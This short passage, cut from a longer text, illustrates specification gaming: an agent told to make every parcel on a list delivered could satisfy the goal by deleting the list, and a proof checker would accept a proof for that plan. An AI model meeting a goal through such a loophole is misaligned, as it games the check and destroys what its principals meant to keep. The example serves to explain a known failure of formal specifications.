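meaning that every parcel on the list is delivered. It can achieve this by delivering the parcels or by deleting the list, and a proof checker would accept a correct proof for either plan.
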